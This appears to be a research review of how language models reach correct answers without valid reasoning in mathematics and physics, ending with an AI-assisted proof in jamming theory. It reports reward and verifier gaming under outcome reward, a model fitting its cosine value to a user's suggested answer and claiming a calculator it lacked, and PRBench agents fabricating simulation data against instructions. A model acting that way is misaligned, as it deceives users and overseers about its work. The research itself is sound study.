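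Other studies of mathematics give very different rates, partly because they define bad reasoning differently. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) gave low reasoning scores to 66 of 996 correct answers (6.6%). *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning on MATH-500, a benchmark that is fairly easy for current models. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found at least one invalid step in 20–40% of the correct answers from three older or smaller models. An invalid step can be an ordinary slip, so this range is not a rate of solution hacking.

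### How well the judge matched the experts

Automatic judging is done by a vote among Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. Each model is given the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. No model votes on its own solutions, which are flagged only if both of the other models vote to flag them.

To test the judge, Ren and colleagues gave each of 300 solutions to one expert with a PhD in the relevant subject, who did not know the judge's verdict. The experts called 103 solutions hacks, or 35.2% of the 293 labels. The team had deliberately filled the sample with suspicious solutions, so this percentage does not estimate how common hacks are. An early version of the judge had flagged 107 of the 300.

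Ren and colleagues also estimate rates corrected for this selection. In physics, the experts confirmed 54% of the early judge's flags and found hacks in 17% of the solutions it had passed. It had flagged about 13% of all physics solutions by the three models in the sample. The corrected rate is therefore 0.54 × 13% + 0.17 × 87%, or about 22%. Hacks that the early judge missed make up about two thirds of that estimate.

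The final judge still missed many physics hacks. Its published error rates imply that it found 15 of the 26 hacks (58%) that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 7 of 72 clean solutions. It agreed with the experts on 82% of the physics solutions, whereas a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 73%.

Ren and colleagues conclude that all their hack rates are lower bounds, since the judge missed more hacks than it wrongly flagged clean solutions. But that comparison depends on how many hacks a sample contains. If the true hack rate in physics were 10%, a judge with the error rates above would find 5.8 of the 10 hacks in every 100 solutions and wrongly flag about 8.7 of the 90 clean ones, so it would report a rate of 14.5%. The judge would undercount hacks only if the true rate were above about 19%.

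The judge's false-alarm rate is probably lower outside this sample, which contains many borderline cases. The judge flagged only 5% of Kimi-K3's physics solutions, which would be very unlikely if it wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. The published rates may well be too low, but the expert sample does not prove this for models with low rates.

The share of solutions flagged also depends on the judge. In another test, Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26% of 300 solutions, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46% of the same set. Some hacks are hard to spot without redoing the work. In one solution, the model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The early judge passed it, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867. In physics, the solutions that the early judge wrongly passed typically asserted the crucial formula or cited an equation instead of deriving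 it.

Some newer physics benchmarks grade the derivation as well as the answer. *PhysElite* (2026) divides each solution into key steps and gives each step 1, 0.5 or 0 points, without requiring the model to follow the reference solution. *PHYRD* (2026), which uses problems from theoretical physics research, does not accept a correct formula alone when the question also asks for its derivation.

Checking steps for errors does not reliably identify hacks, because a numerical search can replace the derivation without containing a mistake, and a genuine derivation can contain a harmless one. When Ren and colleagues ran a standard step checker on solutions with correct answers, it passed 15% of the hacked ones and found errors in 53% of the clean ones.

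### Telling models not to take shortcuts

Ren and colleagues also turned the experts' criteria into four alternative instructions for the models solving the problems. One listed forbidden shortcuts, one required proof that the answer was the only possible one, and one explained the grading while allowing searches where appropriate. The strictest required the model to name its method before starting and mark each key step as derived or guessed. All four allowed the model to say that it could not solve the problem rigorously.

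The paper's introduction reports that, on a hard mathematics subset, the strictest instruction lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%, raised abstentions from 0% to 27.3%, and lowered the share of correct answers without a hack from 41.2% to 35.2%. These figures do not match any of the detailed results later in the paper, which the table also lists.

| Problems | Correct | Abstained | Correct and not flagged |
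|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics subset in the introduction | 50.6% → 37.3% | 0% → 27.3% | 41.2% → 35.2% |
| All three subjects | 41.5% → 33.3% | 0% → 22.5% | 34.7% → 31.3% |
| Mathematics | 52.8% → 44.0% | 0% → 27.7% | 41.8% → 40.6% |
| Physics | 28.1% → 21.2% | 0% → 9.6% | 26.7% → 20.9% |

In the detailed mathematics results, the instruction mostly removed hacked answers. Accuracy fell by 8.8 points, but unflagged accuracy fell by only 1.2. Ren and colleagues argue that the models could not have derived most of the lost answers, because otherwise they would have replaced the shortcuts with derivations.

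In physics, the same instruction lowered accuracy by 6.9 points, and 5.8 of those points came from losing correct solutions with no detected hack. Few correct physics answers had relied on shortcuts, so the instruction mostly made the models too cautious.

The milder instructions worked better overall. The one that explained the grading cut the hack rate across all subjects from 22.3% to 12.6% and left unflagged accuracy almost unchanged at 35.1%. On competition mathematics, requiring proof that the answer was unique raised unflagged accuracy from 51.9% to 56.2%, so some models could produce a derivation when told they needed one.

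A lower hack rate may not mean that the models reasoned better, because the instructions and the judge use the same criteria. A model could learn from the instructions which wording to avoid and still guess. The increase in abstentions is easier to interpret, because a model that abstains no longer offers an answer it has not derived.

### Why training may reward guesses

Ren and colleagues conjecture that the cause is outcome reward, which ignores the reasoning. A model trained this way gets no reward for giving up, but a guess might earn the full reward.

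A common training method has the model attempt the same problem several times. It then makes each attempt more or less likely according to

(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times, deriving the right answer once, guessing it once and getting it wrong six times. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones −1, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives both the derivation and the guess a score of +1.73, so training reinforces them equally.

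Ding and colleagues tested reducing the reward for a right answer with flawed reasoning from 1 to 0. The table shows both rules applied to the group above, and the new rule applied to a later group with five derivations, one guess and two wrong answers.

| Attempt | Outcome reward, early group | Reduced reward for guesses, early group | Reduced reward for guesses, later group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived | +1.73 | +2.33 | +0.73 |
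| Guessed | +1.73 | +0.90 | −0.44 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.54 | −1.60 |

The new rule still encourages guesses while the model fails most of the time, but discourages them once the model succeeds more often. In experiments by Ding and colleagues, the rule lowered the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning and raised accuracy.

Their measurements support only part of the conjecture. Outcome reward did not eliminate flawed reasoning, but it did not make it more common among correct answers either. Flawed reasoning was already common before they applied outcome reward, even in a base model. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with outcome reward, its accuracy rose, but the share of its correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed at around 30%.

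*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) also found that models sometimes reached the right answer to hard problems with poor reasoning, and that this reasoning did not improve during training with outcome rewards.

Ren and colleagues compared successive versions of commercial models on the same problems. The hack rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 and 3.1. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in 4.8. These trends are weak evidence about the cause because the comparison does not show how the companies changed their rewards between versions.

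### Experiments that change only the reward

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on about 9,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps, using the same set-up except for the reward. One copy received only an outcome reward, and the other received only a score for its reasoning.

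The scores came from a marking scheme that Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote for each problem. Each scheme awarded up to 10 points for things such as justifying each step and covering all cases. A smaller model then learned to apply the schemes during training.

A *miracle step* is a jump to a correct expression that does not follow from the steps before it. In one example, a wrong equation gives x = −827, but the next line has the correct value, x = 73. A model trained on outcomes produced 175 solutions with miracle steps, while a model trained on reasoning scores produced 50. The first model also produced 232 solutions that ignored conditions such as a possible division by zero, compared with 113 for the second.

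The number of solutions with mistakes that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase to longer derivations, which give more opportunities for small mistakes.

They also list "numerical coincidence" as a separate fault. In one case, a solution gave a probability of 9/20 instead of the correct 7/22. The problem asked only for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which is 29 for both.

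Many miracle steps may start from an answer the model can already produce without reasoning. Mang and colleagues had the outcome-trained model give only a final answer and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems where the model had used miracle steps, compared with 63% of those where its reasoning was flawed in other ways. They suspect memorisation but say the link is only a correlation.

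Because the two training runs differed only in the reward, the experiment is good evidence that the choice of reward affects how often a model makes such jumps, but weaker evidence that outcome reward causes them. The comparison of faults does not include the model before training, so miracle steps may have been just as common then. The marking schemes also penalised miracle steps explicitly and brought in knowledge from a much stronger model, so the improvement may not come from rewarding reasoning alone.

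The 71% may also be too high. The comparison excluded solutions that Gemini gave full marks under the marking scheme, because the new reward could not have corrected those. If the second model had learned to write miracle steps that earned full marks, the count would have missed them.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) tests the causal claim more directly, though with logic puzzles. The researchers gave models descriptions of trains, some travelling east and some west, and asked for a rule that explained the directions. A proper rule might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. A shortcut is to list the eastbound trains by name, which gives the right directions without explaining them.

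The team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps. For one copy, a program checked only whether the answer gave the right directions for the trains in the puzzle. For the other, the program first renamed all the trains and cars, so that a list of names would fail but a proper rule would still work.

For the model trained with the simple check, rewards under the two tests stayed close until about step 250. The model then began to exploit the shortcut, and by step 500 it scored about 3.5 points higher, out of 10, on the simple check than on the check with new names. The copy trained with new names never developed a noticeable gap. Since the gap appeared during training, this experiment shows that a reward that accepts shortcuts can lead a model to start using them, as well as preserve existing use.

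Evidence from commercial models was mixed. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 took no shortcuts on these puzzles, but several GPT-5 models did. GPT-5 mini's shortcuts rose from 0 to 32 and then to more than 80 out of 1,000 as the team increased the amount of reasoning. But two of the three Olmo 3 models that had received this kind of training took no shortcuts, so the training does not always lead to them.

A better check of the answer can reject a list of names in the puzzles, because the list is not a correct rule. But a guessed formula in physics may be exactly right, and then checking the formula alone can't reveal that the model did not derive it. None of these training experiments used physics problems, so they provide only indirect evidence that outcome reward is a cause of formula guessing in physics.

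Rewarding reasoning can also create shortcuts. Ding and colleagues tried a reward based on the proportion of correct steps before the first error. The model learned to skip the steps it was uncertain about, so its solutions had fewer visible errors but larger gaps.

Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H²R*, combined a reward for the correct answer with one for the reasoning. A wrong answer earned nothing, while a right one earned between 0.6 and 1 depending on how highly another model rated its reasoning. When they also rewarded the reasoning behind wrong answers, 34% of wrong solutions received a reasoning score of at least 3 out of 5, and the trained model's accuracy was 39%, compared with 46% when wrong answers earned nothing. They did not measure how many correct answers lacked a derivation, so the higher accuracy does not show that the combined reward reduced guessing.

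## Reasoning backward from an expected or familiar answer

A model that knows the expected result, from the prompt or from a similar textbook problem, can start from that result and fill in steps that lead to it. The finished text rarely shows whether the model worked backward. Researchers have tested for this by examining the model's internal calculations or by setting problems whose suggested or familiar answer is wrong.

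### A cosine with a suggested answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers asked it for floor(5 cos(23423)), where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4.

The model replied that a cosine lies between −1 and 1, gave cos(23423) as about 0.8, multiplied by 5 to get 4 and confirmed the user's answer. The cosine is actually 0.755, so five times the cosine is 3.78 and the correct answer is 3. (If the angle were in degrees, the answer would be 4, but the cosine would be 0.92.)

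Any cosine from 0.8 up to just below 1 would have led to 4. The model gave 0.8, which is the suggested answer divided by 5. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* shows that when the researchers changed the suggestion to 1, 2 or 3, the model gave the cosine as 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, respectively, and agreed with the user each time.

Given the suggestion of 3, the model reached the correct answer through a false step. A grader who checked only the final answer would give it full marks, but anyone who used 0.6 as the cosine in another calculation would start with an error of about 20%.

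Without a suggested answer, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and gave the cosine as −0.8939 and the answer as −5. The researchers also tried an easier problem that replaced the cosine with √0.64, which the model can calculate. It gave the correct answer, 4, whether the user suggested 1, 2, 3 or 4, although it sometimes expressed doubt while working. In these examples, the suggestion determined the answer only when the model could not do the calculation.

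### Tracing the 0.8 inside the model

A language model calculates each new piece of text with layers of simple units called neurons. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each often responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to reproduce the neurons' output from 30 million *features*. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as the number 5.

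For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to other features and to the next piece of text. They removed the weak links and manually grouped features with similar meanings to produce an *attribution graph*, a simplified map of the model's calculation.

They drew this graph for the point where the model had written "cos(23423) ≈ 0." and was about to add an 8. In the graph, features for the user's 4 and for the number 5 feed into a group that represents dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, and that group promotes the digit 8. The 5 comes partly from the question and partly from the model's own earlier line about multiplying by 5. In the problem with √0.64, the model also writes an 8, but the graph traces it to taking the square root of 64.

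The graph describes the second network, which only approximates the model. To test the graph, the researchers suppressed each of the main feature groups in the original model, one at a time. Without suppression, the model gave 8 a probability of 67% and 9 a probability of 13%. In each of the five tests, another digit became the most likely. It was 4 in three tests, with probabilities from 80% to 97%, 9 in one and 3 in the other. This is causal evidence that the suggested answer and the division by 5 helped to produce the 0.8. The replies to other suggestions support the same conclusion without relying on the graph.

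*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) retells this example but quotes the model as writing "4/5 → 0.8" in its derivation. The reply printed in the original paper has no such line; the expression is the researchers' label for a group of features. A user who read the actual reply would see an approximate cosine but not the division that produced it.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. They also chose the cosine prompt with a clear idea of what they might find. The graph cannot show why the model used the suggestion, because the method does not trace how the model selects which earlier text to use. The example shows that a model can work backward from a suggested answer, but not how often larger or newer models do so.

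### Hints and false theorems

A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to whether it used a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* cites tests of two models from early 2025, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a suggested answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Comparing a model's answers across prompts is more informative than examining a single response. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) describes asking a model a multiple-choice question without a hint, then again with a hint towards each option in turn. If the answer changes with the hint over repeated runs, the hint influenced it, even if the written reasoning never mentions the hint. The study also compares the model's internal activity with and without the hint.

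A correct hint makes an argument harder to judge, because a sound derivation and one forced to fit the hint both reach the correct answer. *BrokenMath* (2025) avoids this problem by asking models to prove false theorems. A false theorem has no valid proof, so any proof a model offers must contain an error.

The test starts from theorems used in advanced mathematics competitions. A language model changes each one into a statement that is plausible but demonstrably false, and an expert checks the result. Another model then sorts the tested model's replies into four categories, from the worst, where it tries to prove the false statement, to the best, where it disproves the statement and recovers the original theorem.

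A physicist creates the same situation by asking a model to show that a coefficient is 3/8 when it is really 5/8. A model that gives the answer its user seems to want, as Claude did when Schwartz pressed it, might argue for 3/8. The most useful reply would show that 3/8 is wrong and derive 5/8. But a model that fails to object may just be unable to solve the problem. A tester can check for this by also asking for a proof of the true theorem that the false one was based on. If the model proves the true theorem correctly but also "proves" the false one, lack of ability is a less likely explanation.

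### Standard physics in invented worlds

A target answer can also come from the model's memory of standard physics. On an ordinary problem, a tester cannot easily tell whether the model remembered the result or derived it, because the answer is the same either way.

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, separated them by changing the laws of physics in three worlds. In one, F = mv, so force determines velocity instead of acceleration. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics. The third, Decay World, has invented laws in four areas of physics.

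Suppose someone pushes a cart from rest with a constant force. Under Newton's law, F = ma, the cart accelerates and covers a distance of ½(F/m)t² in time t. Under an invented law, F = mv, it moves at the constant speed F/m and covers (F/m)t. Pushing for three times as long takes the cart nine times as far under Newton's law but three times as far under the invented one. A model that predicts only that the cart goes farther is right under both laws, so only the ratio shows which law it used.

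Zhang tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in four stages:

- The model reads 10 to 12 everyday descriptions of what happens in a world and works out rules that explain them.
- It rewrites the rules so that someone else could apply them.
- It uses the rules to make numerical predictions about new situations.
- It reviews its own work for errors.

Each stage began in a new session that contained only the final text from earlier stages. A trial passed if the model succeeded at all of the first three stages. Trials in the F = mv and Aristotelian worlds also had to meet a separate set of structural criteria. Six of 15 trials passed in each of those worlds. None of the 15 trials in Decay World passed, even though Zhang did not apply the structural criteria there.

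In Decay World, the models almost never predicted the wrong direction of change, but they often calculated the wrong ratio because they reverted to a relation from standard physics. The prompt for these predictions included the models' own rules for the invented world, so if those rules were right, the models had the correct law available and did not use it.

Zhang inferred this explanation from the models' answers, without intervening inside the models. The inference is fairly strong when a wrong ratio equals the standard one, because a random slip would rarely produce exactly that value. It does not show whether the model, instead of relying only on the stated rules, recalled a finished answer or applied a familiar law out of habit.

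A model can score zero while passing some stages, because one failed stage fails the whole trial. A model that passed each of three stages 70% of the time, independently, would pass all three in only 34% of trials. Fifteen failures in a row are also compatible with a true pass rate of up to about 18%.

A Claude model and a GPT model judged the answers, and a person decided when the two models disagreed by more than 25%. Zhang found that a judge that was reliable in one world was not necessarily reliable in another, which is a reason to rely more on the recurring kind of error than on the exact pass rates.

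The models were poor at noticing these failures. In every world, when a trial contained an error, the model's review of its own work reported no errors at least two thirds of the time.

### Textbook answers in quantum field theory

Models can also give familiar answers instead of correct ones in real physics. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, the framework behind modern particle physics. The problems range from hard graduate exercises to easier research questions, and the team designed or adapted them so that models could not easily look up the answers in textbooks or lecture notes.

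They sorted the wrong replies into conceptual errors, calculation errors, failures to follow instructions, and *strong-prior* errors. In a strong-prior error, the model gives a familiar textbook result instead of the one the question requires.

The screening of electric charge is a simple example, though not one from the benchmark. In the convention where an electron contributes 4/3 to the screening, a particle with the same charge but no spin contributes 1/3. Textbooks discuss the electron far more often, so a model asked about the spinless particle might set up the problem correctly and then write 4/3, perhaps with a remark about "the standard result".

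The best models now make very few mistakes of any kind on these problems. Twelve of the 39 models scored above 95%, so each missed at most three of the 75 problems. The table shows six of the 39. A computer algebra program first compared each answer with the reference, and Claude Opus 5 judged the answers that the program could not confirm.

| Model | Released | Correct | Confirmed by the algebra program alone |
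|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | September 2026 | 100.0% | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 98.7% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 92.0% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 85.3% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 78.7% | 56.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 50.7% | 38.7% |

The ranking depends heavily on the judge. If only answers confirmed by the algebra program counted, Claude Opus 4.6 would rank above GPT-6.1-Sol. The judge accepted another 24 answers from GPT-6.1-Sol and 9 from Opus 4.6. The judge may have been right to accept them, since a correct answer can use a different convention or a form that the program cannot simplify. Still, a small difference between two high scores is weak evidence that one model is better.

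Conceptual errors were the most common kind in weaker models but uncommon in stronger ones. The stronger models usually applied the right physics, and their remaining mistakes included wrong calculations, textbook substitutions and answers to a different question. The top twelve models made at most three mistakes each, which is too few to tell which kind is most persistent.

The "strong-prior" label also describes the answer better than it explains why the model gave it. A model may write a textbook result because it memorized the result, misread the question, or made an algebra mistake that removed what was unusual about the problem. A tester could separate these causes by changing the problem slightly and checking whether the answer changes as it should.

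Liu and colleagues also found correct answers whose written reasoning did not support them. They call such reasoning *unfaithful*. It became less common as models improved, but even strong models still produced it.

Lindsey's team uses "unfaithful" differently, for reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached its answer. If a model recalled a result and then wrote a valid derivation of it, the derivation would be faithful by Liu's definition but unfaithful by Lindsey's. A physicist who wants to know whether a result follows from its assumptions needs Liu's kind of faithfulness, because she can check a written derivation whatever the model did internally. Lindsey's kind matters more if she wants to predict whether the model will succeed on a problem with no familiar answer.

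The benchmark also avoids incompletely stated problems, a common reason for falling back on familiar results. Its makers tested draft problems on a model and rewrote those with missing assumptions, undefined notation or an unclear target. Research papers often leave the reader to fill in these details.

### Simplified methods and invented data

In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues at Peking University (2026) gave AI agents 30 published papers from 11 areas of physics and asked them to program the methods and reproduce the numerical results. An agent is a language model that can write files and run programs as it works. Experts had already reproduced each paper, and the agents saw the paper but not the experts' code or data.

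The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with the GPT-5.3-Codex model, scored 34% overall. It earned 78% for understanding the method and 92% for following instructions and producing the required files, but 43% for correct code and 21% for accurate data. A complete success required more than 90% in each category, and no agent achieved that on any task.

The agents simplified problems and made up data. In a nuclear physics task, the paper calculated how protons and neutrons move in a field they create together. Because the field and the particles' motion determine each other, the program has to repeat the calculation until the two agree. The agent instead assumed a fixed field and solved a much easier equation for one particle at a time.

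The simplified program gave reasonable values for the size and total binding energy of the nuclei, so anyone who compared only those might have concluded that the agent had reproduced the method. But the energies of individual particles were wrong by 6–14 MeV, while the task allowed an error of only 0.5 MeV. These energies revealed the substitution because they depend strongly on the part the agent had left out.

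Another task used a method for chains of quantum particles. The program first builds an approximate description of the chain, then sweeps back and forth along it to improve the result. One agent wrote a "sweep" that only repeated the first stage. Its plotting programs drew exponential curves without using the simulation, based on decay rates the agent had written into the code.

Qiu and colleagues found the same sequence in several tasks. The agent wrote a plausible simulation and ran into errors, slow calculations or results that did not converge. It then filled the output files with fixed numbers, fitted curves or a simple approximation. The task instructions had explicitly forbidden fixed outputs.

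These agents matched the required file format and the general appearance of a result, such as a smoothly decaying curve, but not the published numbers. Some of the invented curves missed the reference data by factors of ten or more. The target was therefore different from the one in the cosine example, where the model reached the suggested number exactly.

Some errors came from familiar conventions. In a study of the strong force, the original paper described quarks by their mass, but the agent used κ, a parameter common in modern programs. It then misread the paper's k, which stood for the strength of the force that binds quarks together, as κ. The resulting program mixed two incompatible descriptions. Qiu and colleagues attribute such errors to the agents' tendency to replace unusual or incomplete details with the most common choice in their training data.

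They explain the invented data partly by *instruction drift*, meaning that early instructions lose their influence during a long task. This fits the sequence of events, but they did not test it. A simple test would be to repeat the ban on fixed outputs just before the agent writes its data files. If the reminder greatly reduced fabrication, the drift explanation would be better supported.

The study does not report what share of tasks had invented data, and its agents ran on models from March 2026 or earlier. The high scores in quantum field theory don't show that newer agents would avoid these failures, because solving a fully specified problem is different from filling in the missing details of a paper and debugging a simulation.

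### The question of intent

People often describe this behaviour in words that imply a motive. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, describes Claude's argument in the cosine example as "designed to agree with the user" and calls it "fake reasoning". The technical paper calls the reply with the suggested answer "motivated reasoning" and the reply with the imaginary calculator "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for whether it is true.

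Deception in the ordinary sense requires a speaker to make a false statement, with some indication that it is false, in order to give someone else a false belief. The cosine experiment provides causal evidence of how the suggested 4 led to 0.8, but no evidence that the model had the correct cosine and hid it. The model's reply without a suggestion indicates that it could not calculate the cosine at all. The graph also does not show that any expected effect on the user's beliefs helped to produce the answer.

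The model's claim to have used a calculator is harder to excuse as a calculation error, because it would be false even if the arithmetic were correct. But a model can learn to make such claims from the many worked solutions in its training text that include them. Training that rewards the final answer could also reinforce a false claim of this kind whenever that answer happened to be right. Neither explanation requires an intent to mislead, and neither has been tested on this example.

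The invented data are more worrying because the agents, against explicit instructions, presented numbers as the output of simulations that had not produced them. The harm to a physicist who relies on those files is the same whatever the cause. The cause could have been drift, a learned habit of completing every requested item, or an aim to pass the work off as genuine, and it is impossible to tell which from the outputs alone.

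Evidence about a model's goals would have to be of a different kind, such as Lindsey and colleagues' findings on another model. Other researchers had trained that model to exploit known biases in the programs that score answers during training, and had penalised it for mentioning them. A feature connected with the biases was active in all 100 short conversations Lindsey's team tried, whatever the subject. Suppressing features of this kind cut the probability of the model adding an unrequested verse, which one of the biases favoured, from about 48% to 12%.

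That experiment links a lasting internal representation of a goal to the behaviour it produces. In the cosine example, the team found features for 4, 5 and division, but did not identify a goal that made the model use the user's answer. They suggest that features for flattery or for following hints might be involved, but their method could not show this. The cosine example therefore neither establishes nor rules out an intent to deceive.

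## A numerical coincidence in jamming theory that was later proved

Starting from a known answer can also lead to a valid proof. In 2014 five physicists noticed that two numbers in their theory of disordered sphere packings, a and b, added up to 1, but none of them could show why. Twelve years later two of them, Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi of Sapienza University in Rome, gave the problem to Claude. They write in *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.7 derived the proof essentially by itself. The *Journal of Statistical Mechanics* published the paper on 1 July 2026, and they deposited the full conversation in Zenodo, a public archive.

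### Spheres that lock together

In Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam*, Zamponi illustrates what physicists call jamming with a weightless box of tennis balls. A few balls fly about like the molecules of a gas. If someone adds more balls too quickly for them to settle into a regular stack, they eventually lock into a disordered arrangement in which none can move.

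Close to jamming, several quantities follow power laws, whose exponents the theory builds from a, b and a third number, c.

| Exponent | What it describes | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | How common very small gaps between spheres are | a/b | 0.41269 |
| θ | How rare very weak contact forces are | (c − a)/(b − c) | 0.42311 |
| κ | How far a sphere can still rattle as the pressure rises | 1 + c | 1.41574 |

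With these values, contacts become about 25% rarer each time the force halves, and gaps become about 33% more common each time their width halves.

Nobody can calculate the exponents directly in two or three dimensions. The 2014 team calculated them for spheres in infinitely many dimensions, where the theory has an exact solution. *How Generic are the Robust Theoretical Aspects of Jamming* (Parisi, 2017) reports that the exponents appear to be the same in every dimension from two upwards, which makes the calculation relevant to real materials. *The simplest model of jamming* (Franz and Parisi, 2015) reports the same exponents in the perceptron, a simple machine-learning model that contains no spheres.

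### How the theory fixes a and b

Near jamming, the spheres have an enormous number of disordered arrangements. In the infinite-dimensional theory, these arrangements form groups, which divide into smaller groups, and so on without end. A number y labels the levels of this hierarchy, with larger y for smaller groups. A function that encodes the mean-square displacements of the spheres at each level shrinks as y⁻ᶜ at large y. The theory also contains a probability density for forces and gaps. Around the point where two spheres just touch, this density grows as yᵃ, in a region whose width shrinks as y⁻ᵇ.

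Dividing out these powers leaves a single variable t, negative for spheres that press on each other and positive for spheres with a gap between them. Two functions of t remain unknown. One is J, which comes from the effective interaction between spheres, and the other is p, which is proportional to a probability and so cannot be negative. Let s be 1 for negative t and 0 for positive t, and let a prime stand for a rate of change with t. The equations are

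(c/2) J″ = (cs − b) t J′ + J − s + (c²/4)(J′)²

(c/2) p″ = (a − cs) p + (b − cs) t p′ − (c²/2)(p J′)′

where J falls from 1 on the far left to 0 on the far right. The last condition uses the combination f = s + (c/2)J″, which also goes from 1 to 0:

∫ p (f′)² dt = 2 ∫ p f²(1 − f) dt

This condition expresses marginal stability, meaning that the system sits exactly at the edge of stability at every level of the hierarchy.

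To find the three numbers, a physicist picks a trial value of c and calculates b from the relation b = (1 + c)/2, which the 2014 team had already derived. She solves the equation for J, then looks for the value of a at which p is positive and behaves correctly at both ends. Finally, she tests the marginal-stability condition and adjusts c until it holds. This gives a = 0.29213, b = 0.70787 and c = 0.41574, to five decimals. These values of a and b add up to 1, although nothing in the procedure visibly requires it and other values of c give a different sum.

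### A sum known to any number of digits

The five printed decimals already make a chance match unlikely. Since b follows from c, a + b = 1 is the same as 2a + c = 1. There are 60 essentially different ways to multiply a and c by whole numbers from −5 to 5 and add the results. Each has a 0.00002 chance of landing within 0.00001 of a whole number, so the expected number of such matches is about 0.0012. Lenz's 6π⁵ match was about twenty times more likely to occur by chance.

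Lenz also had to wait decades for better measurements, whereas a and b come from equations that a computer can solve to any desired accuracy. Parisi and Zamponi describe the relation as observed "to arbitrary precision". But agreement to any number of digits is not a proof. For example, e raised to the power π√163 has twelve nines after the decimal point but is not a whole number.

The relation had support from a second theory as well, which Matthieu Wyart and his colleagues developed at about the same time. They started from the network of contacts and forces in an actual packing and assumed that it is only just mechanically stable. A weak contact opens easily, and what stops the resulting motion is that small gaps close elsewhere, so the numbers of weak contacts and small gaps have to be related. Wyart's group obtained

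α = 1/(2 + θ) and κ = 2 − 2/(3 + θ)

Substituting the formulas from the table, with b = (1 + c)/2, turns the relation for α into a(1 − a) = b(1 − b). Since a ≠ b, this holds only if a + b = 1, in which case the relation for κ holds too. A proof that a + b = 1 would therefore show that the infinite-dimensional theory leads to the same laws as Wyart's, from a different starting point.

### Forty prompts

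After some years of failed attempts, most of the group had moved on, but Parisi was still bothered by the missing proof. According to insalutenews.it's *Fisica dei sistemi complessi* (2026), he saw the problem as a good test for language models because it had a clear conjecture, fairly simple mathematics and a known numerical answer.

Claude first studied the equations numerically and wrote a C++ program to solve them, which reproduced the 2014 results. Zamponi then asked whether it could prove why the sum is 1. Claude produced a first argument fairly quickly. Zamponi read it on an aeroplane and saw at once that the core idea was right, he told Live Science in *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI*.

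The argument also contained errors. Over several rounds, the two physicists checked it and pointed out inconsistencies, and Claude repaired them. They used a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to refine some minor steps. Claude then wrote up the proof, and they edited the text and cut passages they found obscure and unnecessary. The whole conversation, including the numerical work, took 40 prompts. The paper does not list the errors, but it includes a tempting argument for one step and shows why it fails.

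Parisi and Zamponi say they missed the proof because they were looking for a deep, hidden relationship between p and J and had never tried the direct approach. Zamponi told Live Science that a mathematician who works on such equations full time might well have spotted it. Claude has sped up the programming for Zamponi's next project, on packings built by adding spheres one at a time at random, but he has had to supply most of the ideas himself.

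### The proof

The equation for p holds at every t, so it still holds after multiplying both sides by another function of t and adding up over all t. Call the other function ξ, and suppose that it vanishes quickly at both ends. Integration by parts, which moves rates of change from one factor of a product to the other, then turns the equation for p into

∫ p [ (c/2) ξ″ + (b − a) ξ + (b − cs) t ξ′ − (c²/2) J′ ξ′ ] dt = 0

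This is true for every such ξ, but most choices give a useless equation. The proof depends on finding a choice that gives a useful one.

The good one comes from f. Taking the rate of change of the equation for J twice, and using b = (1 + c)/2, gives an equation for f alone apart from one J′:

(c/2) f″ = −c f(1 − f) + (c²/2) J′ f′ − (b − cs) t f′

The last two terms have the same form as the last two in the integral, with opposite signs. Choosing ξ = f(1 − f) makes them cancel. What is left contains three integrals,

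K = ∫ p f(1 − f) dt, N = ∫ p f²(1 − f) dt, D = ∫ p (f′)² dt

and one relation between them:

c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b) K

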